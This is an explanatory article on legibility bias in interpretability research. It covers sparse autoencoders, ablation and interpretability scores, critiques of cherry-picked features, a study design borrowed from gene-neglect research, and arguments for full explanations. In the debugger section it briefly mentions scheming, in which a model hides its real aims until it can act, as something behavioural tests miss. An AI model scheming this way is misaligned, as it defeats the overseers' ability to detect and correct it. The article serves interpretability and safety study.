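# Legibility bias in AI safety research: what gets studied because it is easy to name

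## What it means to study what is easy to name

Legibility bias in AI safety research is a tendency to study the more legible of two equally important things, meaning the one that is easier for a person to describe and recognise. For example, a researcher might have a list of patterns that a program has found inside a language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot. One pattern is active on French text and another on legal disclaimers, while several hundred others are active on scattered words with nothing obvious in common. The researcher has a month, which is enough time to study perhaps fifty of them. The French pattern would be easy to write about in a paper, but the list doesn't show whether it affects the model's output more than a pattern nobody can describe.

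The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Social scientists have used the joke since at least the 1960s to describe researchers who look where looking is easy. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the phrase to AI researchers who, by favouring structure that humans can interpret, may overlook other structure that affects what the model does.

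The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify what they rule so that officials can read it. He gives a short version of the argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Both names suit the locals, but an ambulance dispatcher can use neither, so the state calls it Route 77. Foresters in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony counted only saleable timber, then replanted in straight rows of a single species because such a forest was easier to count. After nearly a century of good yields, the soil was depleted. The foresters had changed the forest to make it easier to measure, whereas the drunk under the lamp only searches where the light is.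 Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI models, also do a little of this when they train some of their tools to produce units that people can read.

### Components, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, because they can inspect every number in it. But they lack an account they can follow, and to get one they have to divide the model into parts.

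Researchers first tried dividing networks into their built-in components, such as neurons, attention heads and whole layers. A neuron is one number that a layer computes from the numbers before it, and an attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Components make poor units of meaning. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer holds more patterns than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons can hold more than 1,000 patterns if each pattern is rarely active and has its own direction, meaning its own fixed mixture of neurons.

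Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. Joshi and colleagues list four things it can mean: a neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's activity, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task). Their own definition is purely geometric and leaves open whether a feature means anything to anybody. A neighbouring field, causal representation learning, instead assumes that true factors generated the data and tries to recover them. Sharkey and colleagues concede that a satisfying formal definition is still missing. The loosest definition, a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit, covers all four interpretability uses and is enough for asking which patterns people choose to study.

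Most recent lists of features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity at one layer. Its encoder takes the layer's activity, a list of numbers $a$, and computes a much longer list $h$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a latent. Its decoder stores one direction $d_j$ for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones, weighted by how active they are:

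$$a = b + \sum_j h_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the sum fails to reproduce. A common training rule minimises $\|\varepsilon\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$. The first term keeps the error small. The second keeps the number of active latents down, in the hope that a sum of few terms is easier to read. Many different dictionaries can do about equally well by this rule, as Joshi and colleagues stress, so a low error does not show that an SAE has found the units the model works with. The dictionaries are also too large for anyone to read in full, so somebody has to choose which latents to examine. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million latents.

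### Testing what a unit does

Researchers test whether a unit matters by removing it and watching the output, which they call ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes ablating latents by encoding the activity, setting the chosen latents to zero, decoding, adding back the original reconstruction error, and letting the model continue running. Adding back the error means that a change in the output comes from the missing latents and not from the SAE's flaws. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy in all twelve pairings of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The controls were equally large sets of similarly active latents.

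Causal importance puts a number on this. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and for a unit $u$,

$$I(u) = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss with } u \text{ ablated}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{loss without ablation}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over some body of text. The choice of text matters a good deal. A unit that is active on one prompt in a million adds almost nothing to an average, and for safety it may be the unit that people most want to know about.

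A unit's measured importance also depends on what replaces it. Researchers have used zero, the unit's average value, and its value on another randomly chosen text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for the constant that does the least damage. They reason that a replacement can hurt the model both by deleting information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and by inserting false information, for instance by making the model treat one text as if it were another. On a standard task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the median component's loss gap under their method was 11% of its gap under zero ablation and 33% of its gap under average-value ablation. The choice of method alone can therefore change a unit's measured importance ninefold, so two units can be safely compared only if both were measured with the same kind of ablation.

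Steering is the other standard test. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity during a run, or subtract it, and see whether behaviour changes. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the model relies on a unit, steering tests whether the unit can change what the model does. If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, researchers can use that direction to influence refusal. Joshi and colleagues warn against also concluding that the model computes its refusals with that direction, since the direction may blend several concepts or exploit a shortcut outside the model's natural computation.

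### Putting a number on legibility

Legibility, $L$, is usually measured by an interpretability score, which is how well a short description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) computes it with two calls to a language model. The model first reads passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a brief explanation. A judge model then receives the explanation and 14 new, unmarked passages: two on which the latent is most active, two drawn in proportion to its activity, and ten drawn at random. The judge picks the passages on which it expects the latent to be active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the fraction of the 14 passages that the judge classifies correctly. A score of 0.8 is only slightly better than the 10/14, or about 0.71, that a judge would get by always picking none,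 if the latent is inactive on the random passages.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without written labels. An evaluator sees several passages that activate a latent and must pick out the one intruder that does not. This measures whether the evaluator can recognize the latent's pattern, whereas the usual score measures how well a label describes it. With either method, the number of "nameable" units depends on the chosen threshold. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a biology model, 61 of 141 latents beat chance (0.20) at the conventional 5% level in an intruder test. The paper used a stricter threshold for its results, an accuracy of at least 0.5.

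A worse problem came to light only in late 2026. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, a version of the score in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In a large public collection of such tests for GPT-2 small, the false items had 3.6 marks on average and the true ones 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marks. Given the number of marks on the false items, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false items) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen found no sign that the judges were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 0.84 on its own is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Comparisons of which latents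 are more legible may still hold, and a definition of bias requires only those comparisons.

The interpretability score $L$ depends on the text on which a unit is active, while importance $I$ depends on what happens downstream when the unit is removed. Labels based on a unit's effect on the output can also fail to show its importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) labelled directions by the tokens they promote or suppress, and found that some with clear true-or-false labels did not contribute to the model's true-or-false verdicts, or pushed against them. The definitions don't link labels to importance, so how often the two diverge across real models has to be measured.

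### A thousand units

Legibility bias exists if, among equally important units, the more legible ones are more likely to be studied. In symbols, $P(\text{studied} \mid L, I)$ increases with legibility $L$ when importance $I$ is held fixed.

An invented example shows why the last clause is there. A model has 1,000 units, and people can name 300 of them. A team studies those 300 and nothing else. Let $r$ be the average importance of a nameable unit divided by the average importance of the rest. The team then covers this share of the total:

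$$\text{share} = \frac{300r}{300r + 700}$$

| Relation between $L$ and $I$ | $r$ | Share covered by the 300 nameable units | Expected share for 300 units at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Positive | 3 | 56% | 30% |
| Negative | 1/3 | 12.5% | 30% |

The team selects units by legibility in the same way in every row. When legibility and importance are unrelated, this works as well as choosing at random. Legibility is a decent rule of thumb when more legible units tend to be more important, but when they tend to be less important, the team would do better to choose at random.

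The positive row also shows how easy it is to see a bias that isn't there. Suppose a researcher ignores labels and picks units with probability proportional to their importance. Then 56% of the picks will be nameable units, nearly twice their share of the population. Someone who tallied the published work would find a strong lean towards nameable units, even though the researcher had no legibility bias.

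Averages can also mislead because a few parts of a network may matter far more than the rest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) collects studies in which a few attention heads are critical and most are dispensable. In BERT, an early language model from Google, researchers could remove 70 to 90% of the heads with little loss. Suppose ten of the 1,000 units carry half of the total importance between them, and a unit's importance is unrelated to whether it can be named. The 300 nameable units would contain about three of the ten on average. They could easily contain one or five, depending on which units happen to have names, and the team would then cover about 20% or 40% of the total importance instead of 30%.

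### Why importances do not add up

All of these shares treat the total as a plain sum, as if each unit worked independently, which real units do not. If two units back each other up perfectly, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero and the sum gives the pair no weight, even though removing both breaks the model.

In a well-studied task for GPT-2 small, the prompt has Mary and John going to a store, and John giving a drink to someone; the right next word is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, out of 2.57, because eight other heads make up most of the loss. Removing the name movers together with those eight heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum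 of the individual effects. The name movers are about as easy to name as attention heads get, but a simple ablation makes them look minor. A study that compared labels with simple ablation scores would count their label as misleading, when the fault lies with the ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind gave the phenomenon its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed single layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. Later attention layers then contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally suppress the most likely token suppressed it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes restored roughly 70% of the drop in the token's score. The researchers therefore distinguish an ablation's total effect, which includes its consequences in the rest of the model, from its direct effect, which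 is measured with every other unit kept at its original value. $I$ as defined above is a total effect, so it already includes the compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later measured self-repair for single attention heads over a million tokens of ordinary training text and found that it was real but incomplete. The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of heads flipped a set of answers, and for 85.5% of those answers no single head's removal was enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%.

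Researchers disagree about how models compensate when their main heads are ablated. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active once those heads are gone. Ahmad and colleagues think the compensating unit was usually already pushing against the answer in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from the main unit, and that ablation merely releases this push. They tested this by weakening the signal gradually, since a dormant backup would respond suddenly after some point, while an existing push would change linearly. They got reliable slopes for 68 of 81 units across four models, and the fitted lines predicted most of the variation at held-out signal strengths. This is good evidence for the units they picked, but they picked them for having legible true-or-false vocabulary. A unit that pushes against the right answer also has negative importance on that task, which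 makes shares of total importance hard to interpret.

A partial remedy is to measure each unit's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main units removed, and look for units whose effect grows. Gong and colleagues did this for the name movers. Their ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. But the researcher has to specify the main units first, so this approach finds backups only for circuits that somebody has already picked out, and the results still depend on the original choice of what to study.

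### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about legibility bias usually contain three claims: that labels mislead, that researchers choose by label, and that safety suffers. They need different evidence.

The claim that labels mislead is a claim about models. Testing it requires measuring $L$ and $I$ for the same units, in a sample chosen without looking at the labels, with an ablation that allows for compensation. High interpretability scores are not enough to test it, because they measure only when a unit is active. Papers often blur the difference between when a unit is active and what it does. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the method supports, often because of a verb like "encodes".

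The claim that researchers choose what to study by its label is about people, so ablating parts of a model cannot establish it. Testing it requires a record of the options a researcher had, the ones they picked, and how important each option was. A clean experiment would give a group of researchers the same feature list, with labels for only half of them. Whether researchers choose by label is a separate question from whether labels are a good guide to importance. If labels are an excellent guide, the habit is harmless or even useful. Researchers could also avoid worthless labels by ranking units by ablation and never looking at the names. The claim also applies to testers deciding which behaviours to probe and funders deciding which problems to support. For testers, importance means how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. For funders, what matters is how legible a problem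 is to the people who approve the work.

Choosing what to study by how easy it is to name harms safety only if the neglected units or behaviours include something dangerous that another way of choosing would have caught with the same effort. Most of what nobody can name inside a model might handle punctuation and word order, in which case skipping it does little harm. Or a dangerous unit might be so obscure that a random draw, a ranking by ablation and a search by label would all have missed it, in which case the miss is not an argument against choosing by label.

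## The charge that easy labels decide what gets studied

Many people accuse interpretability researchers of choosing what to study by how easy it is to label, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do. Most critics describe habits that would fill the literature with clear examples even if every researcher reported their work honestly.

### Pictures that feel like understanding

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition. A researcher looks at a picture or a label, feels strongly that they understand the network, and never makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. A vivid graphic can produce that feeling even if it is inaccurate. Inspecting pictures by eye can also lead to cherry-picking, sometimes unintentional, because nobody can look at every neuron on every input.

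Their first example was saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A map might highlight a cat's ears, and the reader concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. But in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset networks' parameters to random values, and many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network. They looked right anyway because people find edges meaningful. In a 2017 experiment, people who saw saliency maps got no better at predicting a network's answers.

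Leavitt and Morcos had similar doubts about work on single neurons, based partly on experiments in which neurons with clear labels mattered no more than others. One popular method, feature visualization, adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting image can be misleading. For a neuron that responds to static, the method might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron responds to most.

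Published visualizations also tend to look better than typical ones. The cover image of *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, shows pictures that are easy to describe and to form hypotheses about. OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such pictures, lets people choose neurons at random. Pictures for random neurons from a deep layer of Inception-v4, an image classifier, are much harder to describe. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, likewise call visualizations that weren't cherry-picked "abstract and strange-looking". The comparison between the cover image and the random neurons is informal and involves different networks, so it doesn't show what share of neurons people can describe.

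Critics within AI safety make the same complaint about the choice of tasks. According to the published account, GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences with a simple rule. It lists the names, drops any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left. In another sentence, Alice reminds Bob of Charlie's birthday and says that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to predict whom Bob gives roller skates to. The rule picks Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly picks Charlie, so it can do something that the rule leaves out. The researchers had chosen a narrow set of sentences for which a person could guess a mechanism in advance. The critics expect dangerous faults in advanced models to be harder to guess.

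Hendrycks and Hiscott see a decade-long pattern of methods that caused excitement and then faded. Besides feature visualization and saliency maps, they cite a 2021 study of BERT in which the sentences that most activated one neuron had a compelling pattern, which vanished when the researchers tried another dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they slightly changed the task's format, the units explained less. Sparse autoencoders came next but did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the approach survives partly because it attracts researchers with "neat" tastes, who would like to be able to take a network apart like a clock.

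The BERT case fits the charge well, since the researchers began with the neuron's most striking examples. The history as a whole is weaker evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott picked five disappointments to make their point, and they recommend a rival approach, representation engineering, that Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers can also abandon a method because it doesn't work, whatever made them choose it.

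### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether the features researchers showcase are typical. Their target was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper in which Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and presented latents for things such as the Golden Gate Bridge and sycophantic praise. Outsiders cannot inspect that model, so Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. The set has about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and a language model wrote their labels.

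The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when this latent was turned up. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also matched their labels.

Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent with a label about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of tokens. Steering was unreliable too. When the researchers turned up a tennis latent, the model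 changed the favourite sport it named from baseball to soccer, and it named tennis only when they turned the latent up further.

The labels also distinguished poorly between similar latents. Layer 18 has five coffee latents, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how active each latent was on each list, after rescaling. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists.

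Ronge and colleagues conclude that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be representative, and that these demonstrations leave unclear what share of features is less interpretable. But they say they lacked the resources to take a representative sample. They chose their bad examples by looking around, the same way critics say others choose good ones. A person could correctly label the "coff" latent in a few words, but its automated label was wrong. These cases show that labels can fail badly, but not how often they do or whether researchers avoid latents that lack good labels.

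### How clear examples could crowd out the rest

Together, the critics' accounts describe a cycle. A researcher looks through many units and puts the clearest in the paper. Reviewers prefer papers with a story they can follow. Toolmakers then tune their methods to produce more units like the published ones. Nobody writes up the units that made no sense, so the next researcher doesn't learn how many there were and starts from the same kind of example.

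A little cherry-picking is enough to start the cycle. Suppose one neuron in twenty gives a picture that anyone can describe. A researcher who looks at 200 neurons will find about ten such pictures, which is plenty for a figure. A reader who sees only the figure can't tell whether 5% or 95% of the neurons gave pictures like these.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that a flawed paper can pass review if it tells a good story. Reviewers mostly read the text, because they often lack the time to run the code. Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that runs the code, and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, though some failures were as simple as a missing software package. Human experts who ran the same checks needed 2.2 hours per piece on average, and the agent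 found 51 problems they had missed. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, and the study did not test whether reviewers give higher marks to papers with clearer stories.

Some tuning towards readability is open and deliberate, such as the penalty on active latents in SAE training. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, thought the most promising next step for explanation methods was to build measures of explanation quality into training. This wouldn't have to favour easy cases, because their twelve measures include correctness. The risk of favouring them is greater when the measure is people's approval. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match users' expectations over ones closer to what the network does. And if a method gets credit for its best examples,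 its makers have little reason to improve the average or worst case, where safety problems are more likely to be.

### What a striking example can prove

Interpretability researchers can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that a reader who has never seen a latent needs an example, and that a clear example teaches better than a typical one. Biology textbooks also print the cleanest micrograph of a cell. Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is essential for building understanding, and would choose an intuitive method over an otherwise equal unintuitive one.

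Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, go further and defend striking examples as evidence. They argue that interpretability is too young to know which numbers are worth measuring, and that a precise measurement of the wrong thing only looks rigorous. While training SAEs, they once thought a change was promising because of summary statistics, and discovered the mistake only by looking at the features. They trust an observation when it has a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. For example, the cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope in the 17th century were real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them.

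One convincing example is enough to show that something exists, such as an SAE latent for coffee. But a safety team can't use a gallery of latents to work out what share of a model it has understood, just as nobody could have used Hooke's picture to work out what share of objects are made of cells. Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their example is saliency maps, where the structure may come from the image and not the network.

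Leavitt and Morcos would keep the examples, but they advise researchers to show where each one falls in the full distribution and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. A paper could print its best latent beside a random one and state how many latents the authors looked at. That would take half a page and address much of the complaint about figures, though it wouldn't explain why the authors studied those latents in the first place.

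### Little evidence on how researchers choose

The closest available evidence on how researchers choose what to study concerns how they test explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced such a method. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested the method with users.

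*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a later survey, examined 237 papers whose keywords suggested that people had taken part, and found that 54% of them reported a human evaluation. Those 54% amount to 0.7% of the whole explainable-AI literature. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that papers without such keywords had no human evaluation. The survey also covers a much broader literature than Nauta and colleagues did, so their figure of one in five is a better guide to work at leading conferences.

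*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines ten papers from the kind of research that uses SAEs and circuits. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and say the sample can't establish how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, but only from abstracts and basic details, which reveal little about what the full papers disclose.

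This evidence concerns what researchers report after they have chosen what to study. It is good evidence of weak testing in interpretability, but there is almost no direct evidence that labels decide that choice. A team could rank latents by ablation, study the top fifty whatever their labels, and still publish a paper with three appealing examples and no stated assumptions. Another team could pick latents purely by label and then test them rigorously.

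### How geneticists measured neglect

Geneticists have long suspected that their field keeps returning to the same few genes. They could check this because they have a nearly complete list of human genes and decades of indexed papers.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological properties, such as a gene's length and how much RNA cells make from it, to predict how many papers each gene had. For 12,948 genes, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Just 15 properties did almost as well, at 0.61, and researchers had already suspected all 15 of making genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods. But some of the 15 measure how badly people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, which is also a sign of importance,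 so the prediction alone can't show how much of the attention a gene gets is due to ease of study rather than importance.

In a more direct comparison, the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, but had received 13 times as much attention. The signs were poor tolerance of damage or a link to a trait in large genetic surveys. The gap is suggestive, but the two ratios aren't quite comparable. If a quarter of the least-studied genes showed these signs, for example, the first ratio couldn't exceed four, whereas the attention ratio has no such limit.

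Past research also influences which genes get studied. Genes that had appeared in papers by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that other sciences have similar patterns.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which neglected genes drop out of research. These genes might rarely turn up in experiments, they might turn up but go unmentioned, or later researchers might ignore the mention. The team used experiments that test thousands of genes at once and have published lists of every "hit", a gene with a statistically significant result. They then counted how many hits appeared in the papers' titles or abstracts.

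| Type of experiment | Papers | Hit genes | Named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens (switching genes off) | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Transcriptomics (measuring gene activity) | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Protein-binding experiments | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Genome-wide association studies | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

In the CRISPR and transcriptomics work, the hits as a group were about as well studied as human genes in general, but the few named in titles and abstracts were much better studied. The experiments had turned up neglected genes, but researchers left them out of the titles and abstracts. Later papers that cited this work also kept mostly to well-known genes.

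Fear of being ignored does not seem to justify favouring well-studied genes. Across biomedicine, papers on less popular genes tended to get more citations, and for papers using large-scale techniques, popularity made no significant difference to citations. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that might influence which hits get named, and 33 had a significant association in at least one type of experiment. The most informative factor measured on a scale was the number of existing papers about the gene, and the most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public catalogue stocked a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA for experiments) for it.

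These are correlations, and some omissions are unavoidable because an abstract has no room for 9,000 genes. The team also couldn't tell whether authors dropped a gene while planning follow-up work or while writing. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* adds a less social explanation. Understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate with standard methods. They are also under weaker evolutionary constraint, so some of them may matter less.

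### The same test for interpretability papers

Interpretability researchers could copy this design, and in one respect they are better placed than geneticists. Nobody can switch off each gene in a living person to see how much it matters, but a researcher can ablate every latent in a dictionary. Public dictionaries such as Llama Scope also give every latent a number and an automated label, so there is a complete list of what researchers could have picked. The study would go roughly like this:

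1. Collect papers that use a public dictionary, and list all the latents that were active on each paper's task.
2. Measure each latent's causal importance $I$ on that task by ablation, and its legibility $L$ by an interpretability score for its automated label.
3. Record which latents the authors mention in the abstract, show in a figure, or test anywhere in the paper or its code.
4. Check which of them appear in later papers that cite the work.

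If $p_j$ is the chance that a paper features latent $j$, the analysis could fit

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha + \beta_L L_j + \beta_I I_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the base rate. A positive $\beta_L$ would indicate legibility bias. A $\beta_L$ near zero would count heavily against the critics. Comparing abstracts, figures and code would also help to separate a bias in what people study from a bias in what they advertise. If legibility predicted the abstracts but not the experiments, the clear examples would mostly be serving as teaching aids.

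The labels would have to predate the papers, because people write better descriptions of things they have studied closely. The design also can't cover work on private dictionaries, which includes *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Published code rarely records the latents that a researcher looked at briefly and abandoned. Bai and colleagues ask AI research agents to submit their plans, intermediate logs and instructions along with the final report, and similar records could show at what stage an agent dropped a latent. But people may choose latents differently than agents do.

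The genetic evidence also suggests controlling for how hard each latent is to study. A latent that is active once in ten million tokens gives researchers few passages to examine, and it will probably have a poor label for the same reason. If papers rarely feature such latents, the cause could be the label or the shortage of data, and each would need a different remedy.

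## The case for looking for structure that people can name

A preference for legible structure is a bias only if legibility is irrelevant to the goal of the research, and many interpretability researchers think legibility is the goal. They want people to understand how a model works, and an accurate account that nobody can follow doesn't achieve that.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand neural networks fully, a goal that some others had given up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, as the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised his view. Gao proposes that researchers replace parts of a model with their explanations of those parts and check whether the model still works, rather than rely on attractive examples. The model would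 not work if they had explained only what was easy to name.

### A debugger for neural networks

Testing a model only by its behaviour is like looking for a fault in a program by adding lines that print values, as programmers often do. Each run gives them a few bits of information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Gao writes that when they use a debugger to pause the program and inspect it directly, they notice how many of their assumptions were wrong. Behavioural testing works worst when two explanations predict the same outputs, for instance that a model is honest or that it is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims until it can act on them.

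The analogy with a debugger is incomplete because a programmer has already named the variables that a debugger shows. Researchers have to name the parts of a neural network themselves and then show that the names fit.

Gao's other argument concerns future systems, which will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. People who fix broken software by toggling settings until it runs can't tell when the fix will stop working. Gao thinks many of the more practical safety methods will certainly break at some point.

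### Replacing parts of a model with explanations

Gao proposes two measures of progress. For feature quality, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active. A second model, the simulator, reads only the explanation and the text and predicts how active the feature should be. The researchers put these predictions into the original model in place of the real activity and measure how much worse it gets. A natural way to score the result is

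$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{deleted}} - \ell_{\text{simulated}}}{\ell_{\text{deleted}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss with the features deleted, simulated or left alone. A score of 1 means that the explanations capture everything the model needs from the features, and 0 means that they are no better than deleting the features.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer computes. It had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3 8B then predicted each latent's activity from its written explanation. The loss rose about as much as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros, so the score was close to 0.

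The main problem was false alarms. A simulator that rules out 99% of the inactive latents still switches on more than 300 of them, ten times the number that should be on. The real simulator ruled out only about 80%, which would mean about 6,500 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to remove most of these, but the rescaling also switched off latents that should have been active. An explanation such as "mentions of coffee" can therefore get a good interpretability score on 14 passages and still be far too vague to replace the latent.

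Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic have since trained one language model to describe a model's activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). This training encourages specific descriptions, but it could also produce wording that lets the second model rebuild the activity while misleading a human reader.

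Gao's other measure, circuit faithfulness, tests an explanation of how several parts work together. The strict version is causal scrubbing, a method from the safety organisation Redwood Research. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains, a hypothesis about a network implies that certain values inside it are interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether behaviour stays the same. There are two kinds of swap:

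- If the hypothesis is that a neuron records only whether a string began with a double quote, then its value from one double-quoted string should work in any other.
- If the hypothesis is that a neuron is irrelevant to the task, then its value from any random piece of training text should do no harm.

Gao writes that the strongest available measures "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". The swaps show why a high score is hard to get. How strongly a feature is active may carry information, as may whether it is active at all, so a label that mentions only the concept isn't enough. The random values swapped in also bring information from the wrong text, and in a network with thousands of supposedly irrelevant neurons, many small errors can add up to a large one.

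Researchers therefore use weaker tests for now, and Gao measures progress by the strictest test an explanation can pass. This creates an incentive problem, because a team that passes a stricter test may find a circuit that looks no more impressive than older ones. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more, which would also help counter the preference for clear stories that critics describe.

### Training a model with few connections

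A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron has thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with far fewer nonzero weights. They started with a dense model, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places.

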